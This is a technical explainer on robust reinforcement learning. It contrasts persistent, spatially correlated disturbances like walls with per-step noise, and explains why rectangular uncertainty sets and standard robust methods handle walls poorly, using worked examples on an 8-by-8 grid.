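# Spatially correlated perturbations in simulated control tasks, and why standard robust reinforcement learning is not designed for them

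## Background: control tasks, policies and the robust objective

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Training usually takes place in a simulator, where a robot arm can fail a million times with little harm. The agent is then deployed in an environment that differs from the simulator, often in ways nobody anticipated. Robust reinforcement learning tries to limit how much these differences reduce the agent's performance.

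The nominal environment is the simulated one in which the agent trains. A test-time shift is any difference between it and the environment used to evaluate the trained agent. Some shifts are small and brief, such as a motor delivering slightly too much force at one moment and slightly too little at the next. Others persist and cover a region of space, such as a wall across a corridor that was open during training. In *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) call changes like the wall spatially correlated, because their effects at neighbouring locations are related, and write that standard robust methods often overlook them.

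### An agent on an 8-by-8 grid

The standard mathematical description of a control task is the Markov decision process. A very small example that has all its parts is an empty eight-by-eight grid, where the agent starts in the top left cell and has to reach the bottom right one.

The states are the 64 cells, and the actions are the four moves up, down, left and right. The transition kernel $P(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability of landing in cell $s'$ after action $a$ in cell $s$. The process is called "Markov" because this probability depends only on the current cell and action. On the bare grid every move succeeds with probability 1, and a move into the edge leaves the agent where it was. The agent receives a reward of 1 for entering the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other move. A discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 reduces a reward by one per cent for each step of delay.

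A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind assigns one action to each cell. A more general kind gives each action a probability, $\pi(a \mid s)$, and the most general kind lets those probabilities depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, writes its expected value as

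$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r_t\Big],$$

and ordinary training looks for the policy that makes this number largest. The shortest way across the grid takes fourteen moves, seven right and seven down in any order, so there are $\binom{14}{7}=3{,}432$ shortest routes. Each has a return of $0.99^{13}\approx 0.878$. A route with two superfluous moves has a return of 0.860.

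Policies with the same return can visit quite different cells. A policy's occupancy is the discounted time it spends in each state, $d^{\pi}(s)=\sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s)$, and dividing by the total turns this into a share. A policy that goes right along the top row and then down the last column has an occupancy of 1 in the start cell, 0.99 in the next, and 0 in the 49 cells off its route. A second policy chooses between right and down by a fair coin toss until it reaches the bottom row or the last column, where it takes the only useful move. It also needs fourteen moves and has the same return of 0.878, but its occupancy is 0.495 in each of the two cells next to the start and above zero in all 64. Grand-Clément shows that the return equals the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the discounted time spent on each pair times its expected reward, so a reward in a cell the policy never visits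 adds nothing.

### Simulated tasks, and why agents repeat one route

Researchers use tasks nearly this simple. MiniGrid, an open-source package, builds grid worlds out of tiles. According to *BabyAI* (2018), a paper on language learning that uses the package, each tile holds at most one object (a wall, door, key, ball, box or goal), and the agent can stand only on an empty tile or in an open door.

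In MiniGrid's empty room, unlike the bare grid, the agent has a heading. The Farama Foundation's *Empty* page lists turning left and turning right as actions, so a turn uses up a step just as a move forward does. Success earns a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit). The 8-by-8 size includes the outer wall, and the drawing in rlevo, a third-party port, shows 36 free cells with the agent in the top left corner facing east. From there, going east along the wall, turning once and going south takes eleven steps. Going south first and then east takes twelve, because the agent has to turn before it starts, and a staircase of single moves takes up to twenty. So of the 252 ways to cross in ten forward moves, exactly one earns the highest reward, which is 0.0035 more than the next best if the limit is 256 steps.

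Physics tasks use bodies, joints and forces instead of tiles. The Farama Foundation lists eleven that run on the simulator MuJoCo, including one in which the agent balances a pole. Another, Pusher, appears repeatedly in the literature on obstacles. The Farama Foundation's *Pusher* page describes an arm with seven joints that pushes a cylinder to a goal position. At each step the policy takes 23 numbers as input (the joint angles and velocities, and the coordinates of the fingertip, cylinder and goal) and outputs seven torques. The reward penalises the distance from cylinder to goal and, with smaller weights, the distance from fingertip to cylinder and large torques. The cylinder starts at a random position, and the goal is fixed. An episode lasts 100 steps, or five simulated seconds.

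None of those 23 numbers describes an obstacle. If an experimenter puts a wall between the cylinder and the goal without changing the inputs, the agent can detect the wall only when the cylinder moves unexpectedly. The MiniGrid agent's input is a 7-by-7 patch of tiles that does show walls, but an agent trained in an empty room has never seen one in the middle of the floor.

Agents trained in the ordinary way tend to solve such tasks by the same route every time. Part of the reason is a standard theorem that some optimal policy is deterministic, which Grand-Clément proves for finite tasks with discounted return. In any state, the value of mixing several actions is a weighted average of their separate values, so no mixture can beat the best single action. The theorem does allow mixing among actions that tie exactly, and the bare grid has many such ties, though MiniGrid's empty room has none.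 But ordinary training doesn't reward an agent for continuing to mix tied actions, and a small error in its estimates is enough to make one of two equal moves look better.

In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) trained agents to push a puck to a goal on an open surface, then added a barrier. The agent from standard training had learned a single route and almost always hit the barrier, while an agent trained with a bonus for random actions often got around it.

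### The robust objective

Robust methods change what training maximises. The designer writes down a whole collection $\mathcal{P}$ of kernels, the uncertainty set, and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ R(\pi,P).$$

Researchers commonly read the formula as a game in which the designer commits to a policy, and then an adversary, or "Nature", picks the kernel in $\mathcal{P}$ under which that policy does worst. The adversary is usually just a name for the minimisation, although some methods train a second learner as the adversary. In Grand-Clément's basic model, the adversary picks one kernel before the episode begins, and it stays the same throughout. His later chapters cover kernels that vary over time.

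With no limit on the set, the adversary could make every task impossible, so designers admit only kernels within some distance of the nominal one. This limit is the adversary's budget. How designers measure distance matters as much as the size of the limit. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, each transition probability can differ from its nominal value by at most $\epsilon$. Eysenbach and Levine's analysis instead limits an average, and they point out that the adversary can then make large changes in a few states or small changes in many.

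The bare grid illustrates why this choice matters. Suppose any move may fail with probability up to 0.1, leaving the agent where it is. The worst case is a failure rate of 0.1 everywhere, which lowers the return of every shortest route from 0.878 to 0.864. All 3,432 shortest routes remain tied, so training against this set gives an agent no more reason than before to learn a second route.

Suppose instead that the adversary may close any one cell apart from the start and the goal. A policy with a single route has a worst-case return of 0, because the adversary can close a cell on that route and the agent will push against it forever. The coin-tossing policy still reaches the goal in at least 61 per cent of episodes, whichever cell is closed. If the agent is blocked in the interior, it tosses again until it goes the other way. It gets stuck only when it has reached the bottom row or the last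 column and the closed cell lies ahead, which happens most often when the closed cell is next to the goal.

The robust objective can cover both slips and closed cells, but the policy's protection depends on which perturbations the designer included in the uncertainty set. To keep the computation manageable, much of the theory also requires that the adversary be free to choose separately for each state (a rectangular set). This requirement fits a wall poorly, because a wall closes neighbouring cells together.

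Memory can help against an adversary that picks the kernel only once. Grand-Clément constructs a task with two possible kernels in which the best policy must remember the outcome of its first move, because that outcome shows which kernel was picked. A policy that depends only on the current state wins at most half the time, while one with memory wins half the time in the first round and every time after that. An agent uses memory in the same way when it bumps into something and afterwards treats that cell as closed.

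Domain randomization trains an agent for the average case rather than the worst case. The designer draws environments at random from a chosen range, and the agent maximises its mean return over them. Eysenbach and Levine distinguish this from robust reinforcement learning, and the grid shows why. If a random draw closes one of the 62 candidate cells, the single-route policy still succeeds 79 per cent of the time, because 49 of those cells lie off its route. The coin-tossing policy succeeds 97 per cent of the time. A designer who saw only the 79 per cent might accept the single-route policy, even though its worst-case success rate is zero.

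When an agent guards against the worst case, one far-fetched environment in the set can determine its whole policy. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu et al., 2022) describes a compromise in which the adversary picks a probability distribution over environments, within limits, and the agent maximises its expected return under that distribution. This tends to produce less conservative policies.

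The worst-case idea has older roots in $H_\infty$ control, a method from control engineering. *Off-policy reinforcement learning for H∞ control design* (2013) defines it as designing a controller that keeps the ratio of output energy to disturbance energy below a set level. Eysenbach and Levine note that traditional robust control concerns stability regardless of reward, whereas robust reinforcement learning concerns how much reward the agent still collects.

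### Where a shift can enter

So far only the transition kernel has changed, but the action, the observed state or the reward can also be uncertain. Xu and colleagues write one max-min formula in which the uncertain quantity can be any of these four. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with more than sixty tasks, has separate modules for perturbing them.

| Place | What changes | On a robot | On the 8-by-8 grid |
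|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Where an action in a given state leads | The torso is longer than in training | A wall closes several cells |
| Action | The command that reaches the environment | A motor has a calibration error | "Right" comes out as "down" one time in ten |
| Observation | The state that the agent perceives | A position sensor is noisy | The agent perceives itself one column too far left |
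| Reward | The feedback, or what counts as success | The reward reading has a bias | The goal moves to the top right cell |

The reward row combines noisy reward readings and moved goals, which do harm at different times. A noisy reading does harm only while the agent is still learning, because a finished policy no longer uses the reward. A moved goal does harm after training, when the agent still walks to the goal's old cell and gets no reward there. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark of robust algorithms, puts relocated goals and objects in a separate category, semantic shift, because they may alter the dynamics and the reward at once.

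Shifts that enter at the same place can last for different lengths of time. Gu and colleagues let their modules act at every step, once per episode or at other intervals. A motor, for example, can make a new error at each step (per-step noise) or be weak for the whole episode (a persistent perturbation). A slippery floor and a wall also enter at the same place, because both change the dynamics, but a designer who has guarded against changed "dynamics" may have considered only the floor.

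Chen and colleagues ran their algorithms under 273 perturbation configurations and report that the shift a method was designed for does not reliably predict where it performs best. This is a reason for caution about assuming either that protection against one kind of change carries over to another or that it doesn't. When a wall blocked the path, agents that Ashlag and colleagues had trained to spread their time over many states coped better than the comparison agents, which had either no such incentive or an incentive to act randomly. None of the comparison agents had trained against an adversary, so the experiments do not show how an adversarially trained agent would have handled the same wall.

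## How a wall differs from noise

A wall and a faulty motor can both stop an agent from entering the next cell. We can compare them by writing the disturbance as a random function $X(x,t)$ of place $x$ and time step $t$. On the grid, $X(x,t)=1$ means a move into cell $x$ at step $t$ fails, and $X(x,t)=0$ means it succeeds. For wind, $X(x,t)$ would be a force, and for a faulty sensor it would be an error in the reading. The function is random because the tester draws a new disturbance for each episode. A single wall in a known position is a fixed map, and its values are correlated only in the sense that the tester could have put the wall elsewhere.

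Four properties of this function matter here. Persistence is the correlation between $X(x,t)$ and $X(x,t')$, one place at two times. It is 0 for per-step noise and 1 for a wall that stands for the whole episode. Spatial correlation is the correlation between $X(x,t)$ and $X(y,t)$, two places at one time, and often depends on the distance between them. Size is how much the disturbance changes the transition probabilities where it acts, from 0 (no change) to 1 (a move that always worked now never works). Reachability is the set of states the agent can still reach.

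The four are separate but not fully independent, because persistence also affects how large the changes are and how many cells they affect. If the simulator makes each move fail with probability 0.1 and redraws the failures at every step, every transition probability changes by 0.1. If it draws the failures once and keeps them, about a tenth of the cells change by 1 and the rest stay the same.

When a move fails with probability $p$ at every try, the agent needs $1/(1-p)$ tries on average: 2 at $p=0.5$, 10 at $p=0.9$, and 100 at $p=0.99$. The next cell becomes unreachable only at $p=1$, although in an episode of 256 steps, a few cells at $p=0.99$ have nearly the same effect as a wall.

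### Six closed cells on the grid

Three disturbances of the eight-by-eight grid illustrate the effects of these properties. Each affects six of the 62 cells other than the start and the goal.

In the first case, every move fails independently with probability 6/62, or about 0.097, so a shortest route of 14 moves takes $14\times 62/56=15.5$ steps on average. The agent only has to repeat a failed move, and it fails twice in a row at the same spot less than once in a hundred tries.

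In the second, six random cells stay closed for the whole episode. A shortest route survives only if all six fall among the 49 cells that lie off it. The probability is

$$\binom{49}{6}\Big/\binom{62}{6}\approx 0.23.$$

Each cell on the agent's path is about as likely to stop it as before, but retrying a cell that stopped it is now useless.

In the third, the six cells form a vertical wall in one of the six inner columns, from row 2 to row 7, with a gap at the top and another at the bottom. A shortest route gets past a wall in column $c$ only if it crosses that column entirely in row 1 or entirely in row 8, and the number of routes that do so is

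$$\binom{14-c}{7}+\binom{c+5}{7}.$$

A wall in column 2 or 7 leaves 793 of the 3,432 routes open, a wall in column 3 or 6 leaves 338, and a wall in column 4 or 5 leaves 156, or 4.5 per cent. The average across the six columns is 429 routes, or 12.5 per cent.

Every shortest route has the same 23 per cent chance of surviving random blocks, but its chance of surviving a wall depends on its path. Only two shortest routes survive all six wall positions. One runs right along the top row and then down the last column, and the other runs down the first column and then right along the bottom row. By contrast, 1,968 routes (57 per cent) pass through the interior in every inner column and fail wherever the wall stands.

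Most of the drop from 23 to 12.5 per cent comes from moving the blocks to the middle, and little of it from lining them up. The walls are placed only within the 36 interior cells, which most shortest routes use heavily. If the tester scatters six blocks at random over those cells, 14.3 per cent of the shortest routes stay open on average.

Lining up the blocks in a wall makes routes fail together. Suppose two shortest routes share no cell between start and goal, and each has ten interior cells, with at least one in every inner column. When the blocks are scattered over the interior, a given route stays open 12 per cent of the time, and at least one of the two stays open 23 per cent of the time. A wall blocks both routes wherever it is placed, so having a second route does not improve the chance of reaching the goal.

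A wall can block both a route and its small variations. Swapping a right move with the down move after it replaces one cell on the route with a diagonal neighbour. A single swap takes a staircase route (right, down, right, down and so on) around an isolated closed cell. A single swap also gets around a wall in column 2, because the staircase only meets the wall's top end, but a wall in column 5 takes at least ten. An agent whose randomness consists of small, unrelated deviations from a preferred path therefore has difficulty getting around such a wall. *Fade to... Red?* (López and Cruz, 2026), a study of noise during robot training, describes exploration with noise drawn independently at each step as locally constrained. Ashlag and colleagues similarly argue that rewarding random actions typically spreads randomness along one dominant trajectory.

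Randomness at each step can still be enough if there is a lot of it and the gap is in a convenient place. The coin-tossing policy described earlier always gets past these walls, because when it meets one it moves down to the gap in the bottom row. A wall in column 5 adds fewer than four steps on average. But if the tester also closes the bottom gap, which is a single cell, the policy's success rate falls from 100 per cent to 6 per cent, because it then succeeds only when its first four tosses all come up "right".

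Correlation can also help an agent that has a memory and knows what kind of change to expect. With six random blocks, bumping into one closed cell lowers the chance that the cell below it is closed from 6/62 to 5/61. With a vertical wall, the agent can infer from one bump in the interior that all six interior cells of that column are closed and the interior cells of every other column are open, so it can head straight for a gap. The wall doesn't make the task harder in principle, since a route of 14 moves always remains. But six random blocks close both neighbours of the start or both neighbours of the goal in about 1.6 per cent of draws, and then no policy can succeed.

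### Cases between the two

Most disturbances in robotics share some properties with a wall and some with noise. The table sorts eight of them in their usual form.

| Disturbance | How long it lasts at one place | How places go together | Size where it acts | Which states remain reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery patch | Whole episode | Together inside the patch | Small to moderate | The same ones, more slowly |
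| Steady wind | Whole episode | The same push everywhere | Small to moderate | The same ones, unless the wind overpowers the motors |
| Gust | A few steps | The same push everywhere at that moment | Often large | The same ones, unless the robot falls |
| Changed gravity | Whole episode or longer | The same everywhere | Moderate | Usually the same ones |
| Sensor bias | Whole episode | The same error everywhere | Small | The same ones, but the agent misjudges where it is |
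| Scattered blocks | Whole episode | Almost unrelated | Total | Nearly all open cells, usually by a short detour |
| Long wall | Whole episode | Neighbouring cells close together | Total | Fewer, or the same ones by a long detour |
| Moving obstacle | A few steps | Neighbouring cells close together or one after another | Total | The same ones, after a wait |

Changes in gravity show why "spatially correlated" cannot be taken too literally. If the tester draws a new value of gravity for each episode, the change at one place perfectly predicts the change at every other place. Gravity is then more correlated than the vertical wall, where two interior cells have a correlation of 1 if they are in the same column and −1/5 if they are in different columns. But the change in gravity is the same everywhere. An agent that can sense its own motion has evidence of the new gravity from its first step,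 wherever it stands, and the same correction applies for the rest of the episode. A wall that the agent cannot see does not affect its motion until the agent reaches it.

This matters when interpreting robustness results, because researchers have long tested persistent, uniform changes. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, recommended drawing new frictions, masses and centres of gravity for every evaluation episode. The robustness tests in *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) combine changes of mass with Gaussian noise on actions and observations, and those in *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) use the same three kinds of change. An agent that does well on such tests has handled persistent changes, but not a change that is total in one place and absent in the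 next.

The slippery patch is the most like a wall. It persists, covers neighbouring places together, and has an edge. But the agent can cross it, and crossing may take fewer steps than going round. If moves fail half the time on a band one cell wide, crossing it takes one extra step on average, so a detour that adds two steps would be a mistake. The same detour would be well worth taking around a wall with no gap nearby.

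The category a wind or gust belongs to depends on its strength. A robot can offset a steady wind weaker than its motors with a constant correction, but if the wind is stronger, the robot cannot reach anything upwind, as if a wall stood in the way. A gust lasts only a few steps, but its effect may be permanent if it tips over a robot that cannot get up.

A moving obstacle doesn't fit well into a description that treats time and place separately. It occupies any one cell only briefly, so persistence at a fixed place is low. But a closed cell makes it likely that a neighbouring cell will be closed at the next step, so the correlation runs across place and time together. An agent that has just been stopped may not be able to tell whether it has met a moving obstacle, in which case waiting is sensible, or a wall, in which case waiting won't help.

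Whether a disturbance counts as noise also depends on what the tester averages over. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give the example of robots that each behave a little differently. The variation looks random to someone operating the whole fleet, but it is a persistent perturbation for a policy running on one of the robots. Classifying disturbances by how the tester generates them does not show whether they are local or the same everywhere. Chen and colleagues distinguish stochastic, adversarial and parametric perturbations, and any of the three could be either.

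### What experiments show about persistence

Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) made the most direct comparison of brief and lasting disturbances in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*. They trained four kinds of agent to balance a pole on a cart. Two used the standard algorithms PPO and SAC, while RARL trained against one learned adversary and RAP against a population of them. To test the agents, the researchers disturbed the motor command or the observation, or pushed the pole from outside. One disturbance was white noise, redrawn at every time step. Another was a "step", a constant offset that began two time steps into the episode and stayed until the end.

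Step disturbances did far more damage than white noise. All four agents still performed well with white noise on actions or observations, and white noise on the pole lowered performance gradually as its level rose. Even low levels of step disturbance caused large losses, and performance collapsed once an agent could no longer keep the pole up. One exception was PPO, which stayed close to its ideal score with a constant error of up to 5 newtons in its motor command. Much of the general pattern comes from how the pushes add up. Over an episode of 250 steps, a constant push of 1 newton adds up to 250, while independent pushes with a standard deviation of 1 newton typically add up to about 16 because most of them cancel.

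A third disturbance, an impulse lasting only two time steps, complicates the conclusion. Glossop and colleagues expected impulses to be easier than steps, but impulses to the pole and to the motor command reduced performance just as dramatically. Only impulses to the observations did little harm. This is probably because a falling pole does not right itself when the push ends, while a brief sensor error has no lasting effect once the readings are correct again. In an unstable task, then, a disturbance can do lasting harm without persisting.

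Adversarial training brought no consistent advantage across these tests. Results were more mixed in a supplementary experiment with a persistent, uniform change, which scaled the cart-pole's physical parameters by 1.5. PPO's tracking error rose from about 0.2 to 17.6, and the four RAP agents, whose adversaries differed in strength, did little better. One of the RARL agents cut the error to 5.8, but its error in the undisturbed task was 3.0, well above PPO's. Agents trained on randomly drawn pole lengths and masses did best, with errors of 0.33 for a medium range and 0.18 for a wide one. All these results come from one small task, which contains nothing resembling an obstacle.

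A later experiment isolates persistence more cleanly. Del Aguila Ferrandis, Moura and Vijayakumar (2023), in *Nonprehensile Planar Manipulation through Reinforcement Learning with Multimodal Categorical Exploration*, trained a simulated robot to push a box to a target position and orientation. The policy's reading of the box's position was

$$\mathcal{O}(x_b)=x_b+\delta^{\text{episode}}+\delta^{\text{step}},$$

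where the simulator drew the first error once per episode and the second at every time step. Both errors had the same distribution in training, and in evaluation the researchers varied their standard deviations separately over 1,000 episodes per setting.

With no error added, the policy succeeded in 99.1 per cent of episodes and took 4.9 seconds on average. At the largest error level, 0.45 centimetres and 0.09 radians, errors redrawn at every step left success at 99.0 per cent and raised the time to 5.4 seconds. Errors of the same standard deviation that lasted the whole episode cut success to 84.5 per cent and raised the time to 9.1 seconds. The policy has a memory, so it can in effect average its readings. For a box at rest, averaging 30 readings, taken over one second, would reduce a per-step error of 0.45 centimetres to about 0.08, but a constant error would stay at 0.45. The drop to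 84.5 per cent is still modest, given that the persistent error was four and a half times as large as in training.

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, observed that earlier robust methods typically studied only noise that is independent across time. Nylöf, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimality of Affine Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, tested whether protection against independent noise carries over to correlated noise. They worked outside reinforcement learning, on a simulated power network with 20 nodes, and compared a classical controller, one robust to noise that is independent in time, and one robust to noise with any correlation in time. The third had the lowest cost once the strength of the added correlated noise, $\kappa$, exceeded 0.15, and below that it was only slightly worse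 than the others.

The result supports the view that robustness to independent noise does not automatically extend to correlated disturbances, but the evidence is narrow. The controllers acted over only two time steps, so the experiment barely tests lasting disturbances. Raising $\kappa$ also increased the variance of the disturbances in proportion to $1+\kappa$, so the experiment does not separate the effect of correlation from the effect of size.

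None of these experiments varies the correlation between places while holding persistence fixed. Ashlag and colleagues come closer by testing on some grids with a large connected wall and others with scattered obstacle tiles. They describe the scattered tiles as mild disturbances that simulate noise, but each tile stays for the whole episode and blocks its cell completely, just as a piece of wall does. They therefore compare two arrangements of persistent obstacles, and we can infer little from this about how the same agents would cope with noise redrawn at every step.

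## The assumption that each state's worst case is chosen separately

Theory gives a more specific reason than these experiments to expect trouble with walls. The standard fast method for finding the worst kernel in an uncertainty set works only for rectangular sets, which fit a wall poorly. How much the mismatch matters depends on the task, and two walls on the eight-by-eight grid lead to opposite results.

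### Rectangular sets and the Bellman recursion

Written out as a table, a kernel has one row of probabilities for each pair of state and action. An uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular if

$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{(s,a)}\mathcal{P}_{s,a}.$$

The designer permits certain rows for each state-action pair, and every way of picking one permitted row per pair yields a kernel in the set. In an s-rectangular set, $\mathcal{P}=\prod_s \mathcal{P}_s$, the adversary picks the rows for all actions in a state together, but still picks separately for each state. Grand-Clément gives a test for this weaker property. If an s-rectangular set contains two kernels, it also contains any third kernel built by copying each state's rows from one or the other.

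For an (s,a)-rectangular set, the best worst-case value $v(s)$ of starting in state $s$ satisfies a robust version of the Bellman equation:

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\big].$$

To solve it, an algorithm starts from any guess for $v$, computes the right-hand side for every state, and repeats with the new values. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the values converge.

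In the earlier example, where any move may fail with probability up to 0.1, the adversary picks the highest failure rate. The value of the cell next to the goal then satisfies $v=0.9+0.1\times0.99\,v$, which gives 0.9989. Each additional move from the goal multiplies the value by $0.891/0.901\approx0.9889$. The start is fourteen moves away, so its value is 0.864, as stated above.

The recursion works because, once the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces its own Markov decision process, in which its action in each state is the choice of that state's rows. In an ordinary decision process, choosing an action in one state does not restrict the choices in another. A rectangular set gives the adversary the same freedom, so the state-by-state minima together form a kernel in the set. If the set is coupled (non-rectangular), the minima may come from different kernels and combine into one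 that the set doesn't contain.

Grand-Clément proves that the recursion gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor only if the set is s-rectangular once it includes all weighted averages of its members. Running the recursion on a coupled set in effect solves the problem for the smallest rectangular set that contains it, called its rectangular extension.

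### From six walls to every combination of their parts

The argument against rectangular methods starts from the fact that a wall changes many rows of the table together. For example, the vertical wall described earlier, which fills six interior cells with gaps at the top and bottom, makes every move into those cells fail. This changes 24 rows, and the wall's column determines all 24 changes.

A rectangular set that contains every possible wall also contains every combination of their parts. The wall can stand in six columns, so there are six possible kernels. Each of the 144 moves into an interior cell fails under one kernel and succeeds under the other five. The (s,a)-rectangular extension must allow both outcomes for each move separately, which gives $2^{144}$, or about $2\times10^{43}$, combinations. One combination blocks every move into the interior. In others, the agent can enter some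 cells from the left but not from above.

The extension also drops the requirement that a perturbation persist over time. Grand-Clément shows that a memoryless policy has the same worst case against the (s,a)-rectangular extension as against an adversary who picks a new kernel at every step, after seeing the agent's state and action. In the grid, such an adversary can shift a wall into the agent's path before each move. Learned adversaries that act at every step, covered in the next section, have similar freedom.

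Rectangular methods therefore guard against environments that cannot occur. This can lower the agent's return only if some impossible environment is worse for the agent than every possible one.

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compare volumes in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* to argue that the excess is large. They picture the plausible environments as a ball around the nominal environment, and the smallest rectangular set containing them as a cube around that ball. In ten dimensions the ball fills only 0.25 per cent of the cube, and its share shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows. Most of the cube lies near its corners, where many states change by a large amount at once. Kumar and colleagues consider such simultaneous changes very unlikely and conclude that rectangular methods are overly conservative.

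But the worst-case objective depends only on the worst member of the set, and volume does not measure how bad that member is. The picture also describes walls poorly, because a wall changes many states by a large amount at once.

### A wall with two gaps and a wall with one

With the two-gap wall, a rectangular method solves the problem. The worst kernel in the (s,a)-rectangular extension closes all 36 interior cells and leaves the 28 border cells open. The best policy under this kernel follows the edge along either of the two shortest routes that stay open for every wall position, and its return is the same as on the empty grid. Ordinary training on the empty grid, by contrast, gives an agent no reason to prefer these two routes.

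Following the edge adds no moves here because the start and goal are in opposite corners. Suppose instead that they are at the left and right ends of row 4. The straight route then takes seven moves and the edge route thirteen, so an agent that follows the edge takes six extra moves whenever there is no wall. Rectangularity does not cause these extra moves. Any agent needs at least thirteen moves when a wall is present, so even a method that used the exact set of six walls could not improve the worst case.

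A wall with a single gap gives a very different result. Suppose the wall fills a known inner column except for one cell in an unknown row, and the agent still travels from corner to corner. The agent can try to cross from any of eight cells, and seven of the eight moves fail. Each crossing fails for some position of the gap, so a rectangular set must allow all eight to fail together. Only eight of the 256 combinations of open and closed crossings can occur, yet the worst case is determined by an impossible one, in which all eight are closed.

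Under that kernel no policy reaches the goal, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0. An agent that searches for the gap scores the same as one that never leaves the start, so training cannot improve the worst-case return. Switching to an s-rectangular set does not help, because each crossing begins in a different state.

Yet the real task is easy for an agent with memory. The agent goes right along the top row until it reaches the wall, then tries to cross. If the move fails, it goes down one cell and tries again. Each move down also brings it closer to the goal, so it needs exactly fourteen successful moves and at most seven failed ones. That is at most 21 steps, for a return of at least $0.99^{20}\approx0.818$. No deterministic policy can guarantee fewer steps, because the gap may be in the row it tries last.

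A deterministic policy without memory fails even against the eight real layouts, because it pushes forever against the first closed cell it tries to enter. Adding randomness makes success possible but slow. Suppose a memoryless agent reaches the wall in the top row, then chooses to move up, down or right with equal probability until it gets through. If the gap is in the bottom row, the agent needs 114 steps on average to reach the goal.

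Grand-Clément shows that, given a mild technical condition on the set, every (s,a)-rectangular problem has an optimal policy that is deterministic and has no memory. This makes such problems easier to solve, but it also means the method may return a policy of this kind, which cannot cope with this wall. A later section covers agents that switch to another route after a failure.

### Why small balls around the nominal kernel contain no walls

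In applications, according to Grand-Clément, designers typically set a budget for how far each state's transition probabilities can be from the nominal kernel. They often do not list possible walls. One common measure of this distance is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two rows and cannot exceed 1. On the bare grid, a successful move puts probability 1 on the next cell, and a blocked move puts it on the current cell. The total variation between them is 1, so any budget below 1 excludes every wall.

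Such a ball also contains other changes that cannot happen on the grid. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary can send the agent to any cell with probability 0.1 at each step. The worst case is sending it back to the start, which raises the average journey from 14 steps to about 34. If moves fail with the same probability instead, the average journey takes fewer than 16 steps.

Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a changed row $q$ from the nominal row $p$,

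$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_{s'}q(s')\ln\frac{q(s')}{p(s')}.$$

It is infinite whenever $q$ gives positive probability to a cell that has zero probability under $p$. On the bare grid each move has only one possible outcome, so a ball of any finite radius contains only the nominal environment.

If moves in the nominal environment already fail with probability 0.1, the divergence for a blocked move becomes finite, at $\ln 10\approx2.30$. A radius of 0.1 allows a failure rate of only about 0.26, or an average of 1.35 tries per move. A radius of 2.30 allows every move to fail with certainty, so every policy scores 0.

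Intermediate radii do not protect against walls either. A radius of 1.76 allows a failure rate of 0.9. In the worst case, every move on every route then takes ten tries on average, so a detour does not help and the agent does best to keep pushing. If the agent meets a real wall, the same policy keeps it pushing until the episode ends.

This problem comes from using the same radius everywhere. A designer can instead choose a separate radius for each state and action. Allowing complete failure for moves into interior cells and no change for moves along the border produces the edge-following policy again. But the designer has to know where walls can be, and no choice of radii can represent the fact that exactly one of eight crossings is open.

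### What coupled sets cost

The main difficulty with using the coupled set itself is computation. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved that finding the worst case of even a fixed policy is NP-hard for general coupled sets, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time.

Grand-Clément gives a proof that uses a route-finding problem. A token moves through a network of $n$ places. The agent makes no decisions and receives a reward of 1 each time the token is at home, so the adversary tries to keep the token away. The adversary chooses the transition probabilities along the existing links, but the probabilities into each place must also sum to 1, so it cannot choose them separately for each state. The return can fall to $1/(1-\gamma^{n})$ only if some tour visits every place once before returning home, and deciding whether such a tour exists is NP-hard.

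The result matters less for walls than it may seem to, because with eight possible layouts, a designer can find a policy's worst case by evaluating the policy eight times. This gets harder as the number of layouts grows, and there are more than 61 million ways to close six of the grid's 62 free cells. Finding the best policy can be hard even when evaluating one is easy. Grand-Clément notes that maximising the lower of a policy's returns under even two kernels is NP-hard in general. The one-gap wall, however, is simple enough to solve by hand.

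Researchers have therefore looked for coupled sets with a helpful structure. Mannor, Mebel and Xu began by limiting how many states may deviate from the nominal kernel, reasoning that many states are unlikely to deviate at once. An algorithm can handle this limit by adding a count of past deviations to the state, and their later k-rectangular sets generalise the idea. A limit suits the one-gap wall, because if at most seven of the eight crossings are closed, at least one is open. The limit must apply to closed cells, because if it applied to failed attempts, a policy could expect to get through a closed cell after pushing at it seven times. If six closed cells may lie anywhere on the grid, the adversary can shut off the goal with only two of them, so every policy again scores 0.

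Goyal and Grand-Clément's factor sets, also known as r-rectangular sets, couple states in another way. Each row of the transition matrix is a fixed weighted average of a few distributions over next states, called factors, and the adversary chooses each factor separately. Rows that use the same factor change together. This works when a common cause sends the agent to similar places from many states. A wall is a common cause, but the moves it blocks from different cells leave the agent in different cells, so they cannot share a factor. On the bare grid, the factor set for a wall therefore becomes rectangular again.

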